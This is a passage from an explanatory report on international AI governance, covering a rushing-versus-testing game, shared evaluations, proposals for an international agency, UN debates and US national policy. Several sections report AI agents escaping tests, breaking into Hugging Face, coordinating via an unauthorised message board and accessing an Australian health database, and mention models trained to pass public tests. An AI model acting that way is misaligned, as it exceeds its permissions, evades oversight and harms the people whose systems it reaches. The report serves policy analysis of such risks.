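Each developer's best choice changes from rushing to testing when L rises above 500. Rushing always gains a developer 40 of the prize, either 90 instead of 50 or 50 instead of 10. It also adds 8 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 0.08 × L, which exceeds 40 only if L is above 500. But for any L above zero, both developers do better if both test than if both rush, because they split the prize equally either way and testing lowers the risk by 16 points. If L is between zero and 500, both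 would gain from an agreement to test, but each would be tempted to break it.

This is why supporters think shared evidence could change behaviour without a treaty. Suppose both developers believe that L is 200, and new evidence convinces them that it is closer to 1,000. Each will then test out of self-interest. But the evidence has to convince both. If only one changes its mind, it will test while the other rushes and takes most of the prize, and the probability of catastrophe will still be 10%. A company's private test results may not persuade a competitor, which has reason to suspect a trick. Results from a method that both accept are more likely to persuade it.

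In practice, tests reveal more about the probability of a catastrophe than about the size of the loss, but either kind of information affects the game in the same way. With L at 200, a developer would choose to test if it learned that rushing added more than 20 percentage points of risk rather than 8, because the added expected loss would then exceed 40 (0.20 × 200).

Weaker evidence can also help by making an agreement easier to enforce. At L = 200, rushing beats testing by 24 (40 − 16), so a penalty would have to be larger than 24 to deter it. At L = 400, a penalty larger than 8 would be enough. Quicker tests have a similar effect. If the delay from testing were so short that a lone rusher got 60 of the prize instead of 90, the rusher would gain only 10, and testing would be the better choice whenever L was above 125.

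Evidence can also weaken the case for testing. If two developers had feared an L of 1,000 and then learned that it was 200, both would start to rush.

OpenAI's breach in July showed that evidence can change behaviour. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. It also helped convince Amodei, at a competing company, that the whole industry should slow down. No treaty required either response. But the breach was a public accident with named victims, and a worrying test score may be much easier to dismiss.

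*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a way for developers to act on such evidence together. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers are told and pause related work too, while people study the new capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes once the models meet predefined safety thresholds. In the simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it.

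The game's most important simplification is that developers bear the losses from a catastrophe themselves. Most of the harm would fall on other people, and a company can't lose more than it owns. L could therefore be enormous for the world but below 500 for the company, in which case even perfect evidence would not make testing the company's own best choice. The Paris signatories recognised part of this problem and want laws to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Such laws could raise L for developers.

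Unlike the game, the real competition also involves more than two developers and lasts for years. A developer that expects to need others' cooperation later has an extra reason to test now, but one that can rush in secret has less reason to test. The game assumes that testing alone makes a model safer, but a test helps only if someone acts on the result. Some governments would also regard a rival's victory as a disaster in itself. If that fear doubled their gain from rushing, to 80, they would choose to test only if L exceeded 1,000.

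### How much one company can do alone

Amodei has long argued that competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice. He reports a similar effect with some customers and journalists. If he is right, a developer that tests carefully makes up some of what it loses by doing so, and the gain from rushing is smaller than in the game.

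In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a safety-minded company at the front of the field pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei accepts that a company has more influence when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He now thinks the race to the top needs help. Anthropic could take one step in his September plan alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second step, common limits on the pace of progress, would require cooperation from the other companies, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. A third step would require cooperation from other countries, including authoritarian ones.

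Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. It expected one laboratory's pause to achieve much less than a joint one, according to Fudan University's summary of its reasoning. In a report published the day before, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

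Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

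The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The shorter waiting period would matter more, because it applies again with each new model. If it stayed in force the whole time AI was speeding up its own development, the forecasters expect it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei has also proposed a *legal* waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would postpone full automation by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They call these figures highly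 uncertain and generously assumed that the law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Some of the difference between the two waiting periods' effects would come from the longer wait, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of acting together.

They also measure time gained, and Anthropic's main aim was a better-protected and better-aligned model, which it could achieve even if the rest of the world didn't slow down. The delay is therefore good evidence that one company can make its own model safer at some sacrifice, and fairly good evidence that it can't do much about the overall pace. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. But Lifland means a negotiated slowdown, which goes much further than joint testing.

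Some critics don't want company leaders to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might well benefit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. That is a reason to keep companies from writing the common standards, but it doesn't make common standards a bad idea. Governments that test together can use a company's proposals without letting the company judge the results.

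### What pooling would save

A good safety test is expensive to build but fairly cheap to reuse. OpenAI's biology test, for example, needed scientists to write the questions and experts to provide a human score. Another tester who had both would only have to run the next model through the questions.

Suppose a test costs 10 to build and 1 to run, and the Network's ten members all want to check the same model. Together they spend 110 if each builds and runs its own test, but only 20 if one member builds the test and all ten run it. Having one member run the test for everyone would lower the total to 11, but that saves only 9 more, and nobody would have checked the result.

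Pooling would also make results easier to compare. UK AISI's simulated exercise and OpenAI's decoy test gave different results on whether Astra attacks outside targets, and readers can't tell which difference in the set-ups was responsible. The standard format that the Paris signatories promised could require testers to record details such as the instructions and the difficulty of the task. Similarly, Bengio wants a common definition of an AI incident because nobody can add up reports from countries that count different things.

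Countries without leading AI companies have the most to gain. Kenya and Moldova signed the September appeal, and Sierra Leone signed in Paris. People in these countries use frontier models and would suffer from a pandemic or a large cyberattack like anyone else, but their governments have little leverage to demand early access to models from American or Chinese companies. A shared repository would give them methods and results they could not afford to produce. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned the Security Council about the gap between a few powerful countries and the rest of the world. After the attack on his company, he also wanted developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so others could learn from them.

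Everyone who uses a common test has the same blind spots. If UK AISI had adopted OpenAI's decoy test, both might have reported that Astra left outside targets alone. Developers could also train a model to pass a public test, or the questions could end up in the training data by accident. The score would then improve without the model becoming any safer.

Supporters can answer that governments can share tools, formats and results while keeping several different tests, some of them secret. The Paris signatories agreed to publish only non-sensitive findings, and the UK and Canada plan to share sensitive ones through intelligence channels. Governments would still keep most of the saving. In the example above, if the members built two tests independently and all ten ran both, they would spend 40 instead of 110, although they would have two designs to learn from instead of ten.

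## The case for an international institution

Governments that share tests can still ignore the results. Under the Paris Declaration, a member that found a dangerous model could warn the others, but nobody would have to delay the model or let inspectors in. Some supporters of cooperation therefore want a standing international body with its own staff and legal powers. The September appeal led by Finland asked UN members to explore a body that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. More than 30 countries had signed the appeal by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

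The game between two developers shows what an international body could add. If each developer would lose 200 in a catastrophe, rushing beats testing by 24, so shared evidence alone won't stop either of them from rushing. If a body catches a rushed model with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, testing becomes the better choice when *p* × *F* is more than 24. A body that catches half of all rushed models needs a penalty above 48. One that catches a tenth of them needs a penalty above 240, which is more than twice the prize the developers are competing for. In this game, inspections and penalties achieve little without each other, and a group of willing states that has neither leaves *p* × *F* close to zero.

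### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call a ministerial meeting on AI on the 23rd. The Council had debated AI before, but had never focused specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems. Because the Council is responsible for international peace and security, France had to explain why it should discuss a commercial technology. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that can be used for harmful as well as peaceful ends.

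Recent incidents had made the subject urgent. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days during the July breach of the company. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its own models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Australian case is stronger evidence than the Hugging Face breach that AI risks cross borders, because an American company's agent had reached a foreign government's data.

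Yoshua Bengio told the Council that agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", according to the speech text on his website. Xinhua reported that he named concentration of power as a major threat alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and called for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition traps them. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies could slow down if they chose. The companies could do so together, but one that slowed down alone would lose ground, which is a reason to want an institution.

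Bengio's most demanding proposal was to license frontier AI, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, compared to licensing nuclear power. A nuclear plant's operator must satisfy a regulator before switching the plant on. Only national regulators issue these licences, so countries could similarly license AI developers under their own laws and use an international body to keep the requirements equally strict.

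The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI must not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's delegate said that each country should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus. The United States opposed global governance outright.

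China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and wanted developing countries to have more say. He called for countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, and invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed. Xinhua's account of the speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), includes no proposal for licences, inspections of developers or limits on frontier models. China and Bengio both want global governance, but agreement on a framework would not by itself give anyone the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

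### What the UN panel and Global Dialogue can do

The UN already has two bodies for AI, but neither is the institution these supporters want. All 193 member states committed to more cooperation on AI in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help countries reach agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, in Geneva.

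In September the panel published an account of the July breach, describing how OpenAI's agents had escaped and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Its mandate allowed it to explain the danger to every government, but gave it no power to demand OpenAI's logs, inspect the company or order changes. The Dialogue can't do these things either. It gives governments a place to negotiate, but any binding rules would need a separate legal basis.

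UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to build on both. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. They should also work towards a multilateral framework for managing the risks, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted AI companies to be held to account, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are. Guterres did not specify who would provide the oversight or what they could compel. He is leaving office after ten years, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for this work.

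### What an institution would do

International lawyers have begun to argue that such a system is necessary and possible. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the company leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such efforts can build on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. After public warnings from the companies, a government would find it harder to claim ignorance. But the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it would usually hear it after the damage was done, whereas an international institution could act earlier.

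Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Such checks matter because states may refuse an agreement if they can't tell whether others are keeping it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

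A new body's first job would be to set standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define the dangerous level of help with biological weapons differently. The body could set one definition, the tests for it and the evidence a developer must provide. It could also set a shared limit on acceptable risk, which the Paris signatories did not set.

National regulators could do most of the daily work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield suggests national systems in which governments assess and approve models in advance, receive reports on how data centres are used, and control release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these systems. Its inspectors might, for example, check a sample of a regulator's decisions and visit a developer to see whether its records match what it told the regulator. The agency would then need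 far fewer staff than one that tested every model itself.

The body could also investigate incidents. After the breach of its health database, Australia would want to know what the agent had been told to do, what it copied and whether it went elsewhere. Much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's logs in the United States, and at present Australia has to rely on the company or the American government to provide it. A treaty could give international investigators a right to see the logs, and they could warn other countries if the agent had tried the same method there.

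Suppose a national institute finds that a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to run a cyberattack on a power grid without help. The agency's staff would repeat the test, since a mistake in the set-up could cause a false alarm. If they got the same result, they would notify the member states and call a meeting within a few days. The members could require stronger safeguards, restrict the model, or ask developers of similar models to pause.

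Proposals differ in how much they leave to a meeting of governments. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would pause AI development when AI safety institutes find its risks unacceptable. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would go much further and prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence under present conditions. An automatic pause takes effect faster than governments can meet, but a faulty test could then stop an industry. Meeting first lets governments weigh the evidence, though the model may spread while they fail to agree. One compromise would be a short automatic pause that ends unless members vote to extend it. Members would then have time to check the test result, and the testers would not have the final decision.

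### What the nuclear, aviation and climate bodies can compel

Supporters often point to older institutions as proof that countries can govern dangerous technologies together. In September 2025, Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety, according to UN News. These precedents are useful, but they work in different ways and none fits AI closely.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the strongest inspection powers. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it. Much of this work involves comparing a plant's records with the material on site. If a plant has received 100 kilograms of plutonium and shipped 60, inspectors should find 40. If they find 31, then 9 kilograms are missing, which is more than the 8 kilograms the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.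 If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

This method doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Advanced chips are a better target, since inspectors can count them. Belfield therefore proposes supporting the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for advanced chips that builds on existing export controls. But the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

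The nuclear comparison has a bigger political problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, which accept inspections only voluntarily. Under the same arrangement for AI, inspections would be mandatory for data centres in Kenya but voluntary for those in the United States and China. An AI agency would have to start with the five nuclear powers.

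The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is closer to what Belfield wants. It adopts standards for aircraft, crews and airports, and each member state must follow them or report how its own rules differ. It also audits national regulators. ICAO can't ground an airline, but countries can refuse to let unsafe airlines fly to them. The EU, for example, bans a list of airlines from its airspace. Governments could similarly bar a developer from selling to their companies and public services if its home regulator didn't meet international standards.

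Officials can stop an aircraft where it lands, though. People can reach a model over the internet or download its weights, so a ban on sales would reduce the developer's income more than the model's spread. Aviation officials also have decades of crash investigations to learn from, while AI evaluators still get conflicting results from similar tests of the same model, as UK AISI and OpenAI did with Astra. A body that set detailed rules now might make developers follow a bad test for years.

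Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) review published research, and governments approve the summary line by line. This gives negotiators a common account of the evidence, but the IPCC cannot compel anyone to act on it. Countries make any commitments through treaties such as the Paris Agreement of 2015. The UN's AI panel has a similar role but less time. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Companies also hold much of the best evidence about AI, and the panel has no right to see it.

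### Slow treaties, vetoes and absent states

The Stimson Center observed in *AI on the Agenda* that technology changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus, and that many of the UN's procedures date from the age of telegrams. The nuclear record supports this worry, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bomb.

Countries have sometimes moved much faster. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they negotiated a convention requiring governments to give early notice of nuclear accidents, and it took effect the following month. This fits the argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on AI may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Supporters can prepare by drafting the treaty and training inspectors now. The treaty could also let the institution update technical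 standards by vote, as ICAO does, so countries wouldn't need a new treaty for each generation of models. But the crisis that persuades governments might be the disaster the institution was supposed to prevent. The July breach was serious enough to bring AI to the Security Council, and it has so far produced voluntary declarations.

The Security Council can bind every UN member without a new treaty. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and the positions the United States and Russia took in September make a binding one on frontier AI very unlikely for now.

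A separate organisation could decide by majority vote. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council without unanimous support, although the veto applies again when the Council considers sanctions. Majority voting doesn't stop a powerful member from disabling an institution in other ways. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by keeping officials in post until members replaced them and by setting penalties in advance, although no voting rule would force a superpower to obey.

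States can also refuse to join a treaty or withdraw from it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, and inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations in 1992. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The inspectors had given plenty of warning, but other governments failed to act on it effectively.

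Supporters reply that members could make joining worthwhile by sharing chips, models and access to their markets only with countries that accept the rules. Members would have some leverage even without the United States. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. But using that leverage against the United States or China would invite retaliation, and the Netherlands seems unlikely to do so alone. Without those two countries, an institution could improve on joint testing among its members, but it couldn't control most frontier development.

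If the two powers did join, they might dominate the institution, because they would have most of the experts and could threaten to withhold money or access. AI companies could gain influence too. Komaitis warns that governments risk depending on these companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He prefers a network of independent expert bodies modelled on how the internet is run, where one organisation develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify devices, and no single organisation runs everything.

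Komaitis is right that an agency without its own experts would be weak, and a network would be harder to capture. His comparison is less convincing when it comes to enforcing safety rules. A company that ignores an internet standard usually hurts itself, because its products stop working with everyone else's, whereas a developer that skips a safety test may get ahead. A network could supply independent tests, but some authority would still have to act on the results. An article in Völkerrechtsblog, a website on international law, compares four kinds of organisation and favours one that governments run with the participation of experts and civil society. Such an organisation could combine some of the network's independence with the power to make rules, provided that the experts could publish findings that governments disliked.

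Poorer countries have reason to distrust any new body that the AI powers design. The Security Council has no permanent member from Africa or Latin America, and Guterres said that most states have had little say in the technologies that will shape their futures. A universal organisation could give each state a vote, but a government without specialists might have to vote on a test report it could not assess. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries that gave up nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer computing power, training and access to tested models to countries that accept its rules. According to Hickok and colleagues, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building countries' skills in July. These could provide some of that help before a treaty is agreed.

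## The case for national control with narrow agreements

The US government wants each country to test and regulate AI under its own laws, work with allies where that helps, and make limited agreements with rivals about specific dangers. It fears that an international body would hold back American companies, whereas poorer countries fear that the AI powers would dominate such a body.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, put this position to the Security Council in September 2026. Borenstein and Peltz quote him as saying that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and he didn't think they justified a new global body to restrain it either. He didn't object to governments talking, but said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He also said the US wanted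 its allies to share in AI's benefits. The speech was a statement of policy and did not bind any company or government.

He had told the Council much the same a year earlier. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of that 2025 speech, interpreted it to mean that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. The agent breaches of summer 2026 did not change that position.

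Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the alternative the US would prefer at a Washington summit in June 2026, where he said countries should seek "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A country would form partnerships with other free-market economies rather than try to build every layer of AI technology at home, and it would measure its independence by what it contributed to future breakthroughs. His argument was mainly economic. A country could contribute a great deal to the next generation of chips and still have no say in how anyone tests the models that run on them.

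### Voters, secrets and the lead over China

Supporters of national control argue first that someone must answer for the decision to release or block a model. If a government gets it wrong, voters can remove it, courts can overrule it and legislators can change the law. Voters cannot remove the staff of an international agency.

National governments can also act without waiting for a treaty. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. This affected users in other countries, who can't vote in American elections. The paper's title also points to a further problem, which is that a government that can only do nothing or shut a model down will find it hard to respond sensibly to uncertain evidence.

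Accountability doesn't necessarily lead to light regulation either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump, however, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Even China's leader, Xi Jinping, disagreed with him, according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026).

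The argument about secrets is stronger. Testers often need a version of a model without its safeguards, and they may discover flaws in widely used software. Each institute that has the model or knows about the flaw is another place from which it could leak. If each of ten institutes had a 3% chance of leaking a flaw before engineers fixed it, and those risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The 3% is illustrative, but the risk does grow with the number of people who know.

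Some of these discoveries could affect whole countries. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). If the attack had been practical, the US government would have wanted time to protect its own systems before a rival learned of it. But allies may rely on the same encryption, and they would remain exposed while the US kept the discovery secret. The argument therefore supports limiting the discovery to a small group for a short time more than it supports permanent secrecy.

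The race with China is another argument for national control. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump said that the US would reject efforts to control the technology as it tries to win. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a safety rule delayed American developers by three months and Chinese developers ignored it, a six-month lead would shrink to three months, but the lead would stay the same if both sides obeyed.

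The argument depends on whether China would cheat and whether anyone would notice. Supporters of national control have some historical reason for suspicion, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspectors, while secretly running a large weapons programme. That is a good reason to distrust promises that nobody can check, including any narrow agreement that relies on trust, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement with inspections.

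Being ahead also protects a country only from its rivals' models, not from models built at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from an American company. And fear of losing can push both sides to rush, as in the game between two developers.

Supporters also worry about who would write and enforce global rules. Authoritarian governments could vote on the standards, and their inspectors might learn trade secrets while visiting American laboratories. But some of those governments have similar worries. Russia's delegate also favoured national controls and wanted any dialogue to stay between governments, as Xinhua reports.

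### What the US government asks of its companies

A national government could require tests by law and block any model that failed them. The Trump administration has mostly chosen voluntary measures instead.

The first is a framework for testing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and officials had finished it by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government assesses a model's hacking ability before the model is released, but companies can decline to take part. The framework doesn't cover help with biological weapons. Testing before release can also come too late, because OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face in July.

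On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, monitor them, bring in independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and have their boards oversee the work. They also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment addresses the July breach more directly than the testing framework does.

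The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as only "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

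The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced some, after its AI task force met the six companies:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

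The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The board review is only an aim, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the standards are internal, two companies could set very different ones and both meet the deadline. None of the announced terms requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in an audit.

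The task force may not produce stricter rules. Its purpose includes preventing "overregulation", and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Trump said in September that he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough. In his November essay, he suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside AI companies, and the waiting period before a new model can help develop the next. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases.

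David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies shape its rules to suit themselves. He wrote that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell "a single model family". He argued that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

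Suppose an assessment costs $1 million per model. A large company with one family of models might pay that once, out of billions of dollars in sales. A smaller company that adapts 200 models for different customers would have to pay $200 million and would probably close. The large company would then have fewer competitors, even if nobody intended that.

Legislators could avoid much of this by exempting small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and customise. An exemption based on ability would work better than one based on size. A business that had adapted a harmless model to sort invoices could show with a cheap test that the model was far below any dangerous threshold, and skip the full assessment.

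Sacks was criticising a plan for a national law. His argument also applies to global rules, which would impose similar fixed costs and be harder to repeal because many governments would have to agree. But companies can influence national governments too. The Straits Times reported that some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run AI companies or invest in them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. The donations make it hard to argue that national control solves the problem of capture, though they don't prove that anyone bought lenient treatment.

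### Agreements with China and with allies

Rivals can sometimes agree on a narrow matter because both gain from it and neither has to reveal much. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, and the Americans would not have to hand over the model. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, although neither trusted the other with its weapons.

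The US and China have taken a first step towards this. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After the summit, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios's report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel is useful only if the country responsible notices the incident and is willing to admit it. It also can't replace testing, because it is used after an accident has happened.

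Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Their governments' accounts of what they agreed differ, and the more specific promises came from what officials said afterwards:

| Source | What it says about AI |
|---|---|
| China's account of the talks | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Trump, speaking afterwards | The leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed; he gave no details |
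| Bessent, speaking afterwards | The leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

Catherine Thorbecke reported the first two statements in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and Voice of America reported the third in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement released after the talks included the promise Bessent described. By comparison, when Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House put in writing that both leaders wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

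An oral promise leaves too much undefined. Human involvement in a military decision could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches the system on in the morning. Neither government has announced an agreement to test models together or to admit the other's inspectors.

The US has gone further with allies on protecting AI technology. In mid-November it agreed with eight partners to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The agreement could improve safety indirectly if it makes model weights harder to steal, but protecting a model from theft does not show whether it is safe to use. It could also make China less willing to report its own accidents to the US.

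### What a national tester cannot see

The best objection to national control is that a government can't test models without access to them. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, but they can't examine a closed one unless its developer agrees. The problem is much worse for most other countries because they have no frontier developers. Even an excellent Kenyan law on pre-deployment testing, for example, would have no domestic frontier developer to apply to.

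Supporters of national control could reply that allies can share results case by case. If British testers found that a model could attack hospital software, they could send the details to Washington and Ottawa through intelligence channels the same day. Before sending them, the testers could check whether the report would reveal a secret method or an unrepaired flaw, and they would not have to promise to share every later result. The arrangement between the UK and Canada already allows the two countries to share sensitive reports like this.

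This would work well for an urgent warning about a danger that all the allies face, but less well when a result embarrassed one ally's leading company or a spy agency wanted to exploit a flaw. Even close allies can disagree about access, as the dispute over British testing of American models shows.

Case-by-case sharing also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose an ally tests 100 models, finds that 20 are dangerous, and warns its partners about only 10 of those. The partners hear nothing about the other 90, of which 10 are dangerous, so silence lowers the chance that a given model is dangerous only from 20% to about 11%. If the ally had promised to report every dangerous model, and its tests were reliable, silence would be good evidence that a tested model was safe.

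Joint testing among allies would solve this problem, but they would still need China's consent to access closed Chinese models. Allies that want to keep control of their secrets could at least promise to tell one another whether they have tested a given model and whether it crossed a threshold, then decide case by case how much detail to add.

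## The case against putting extreme risk first

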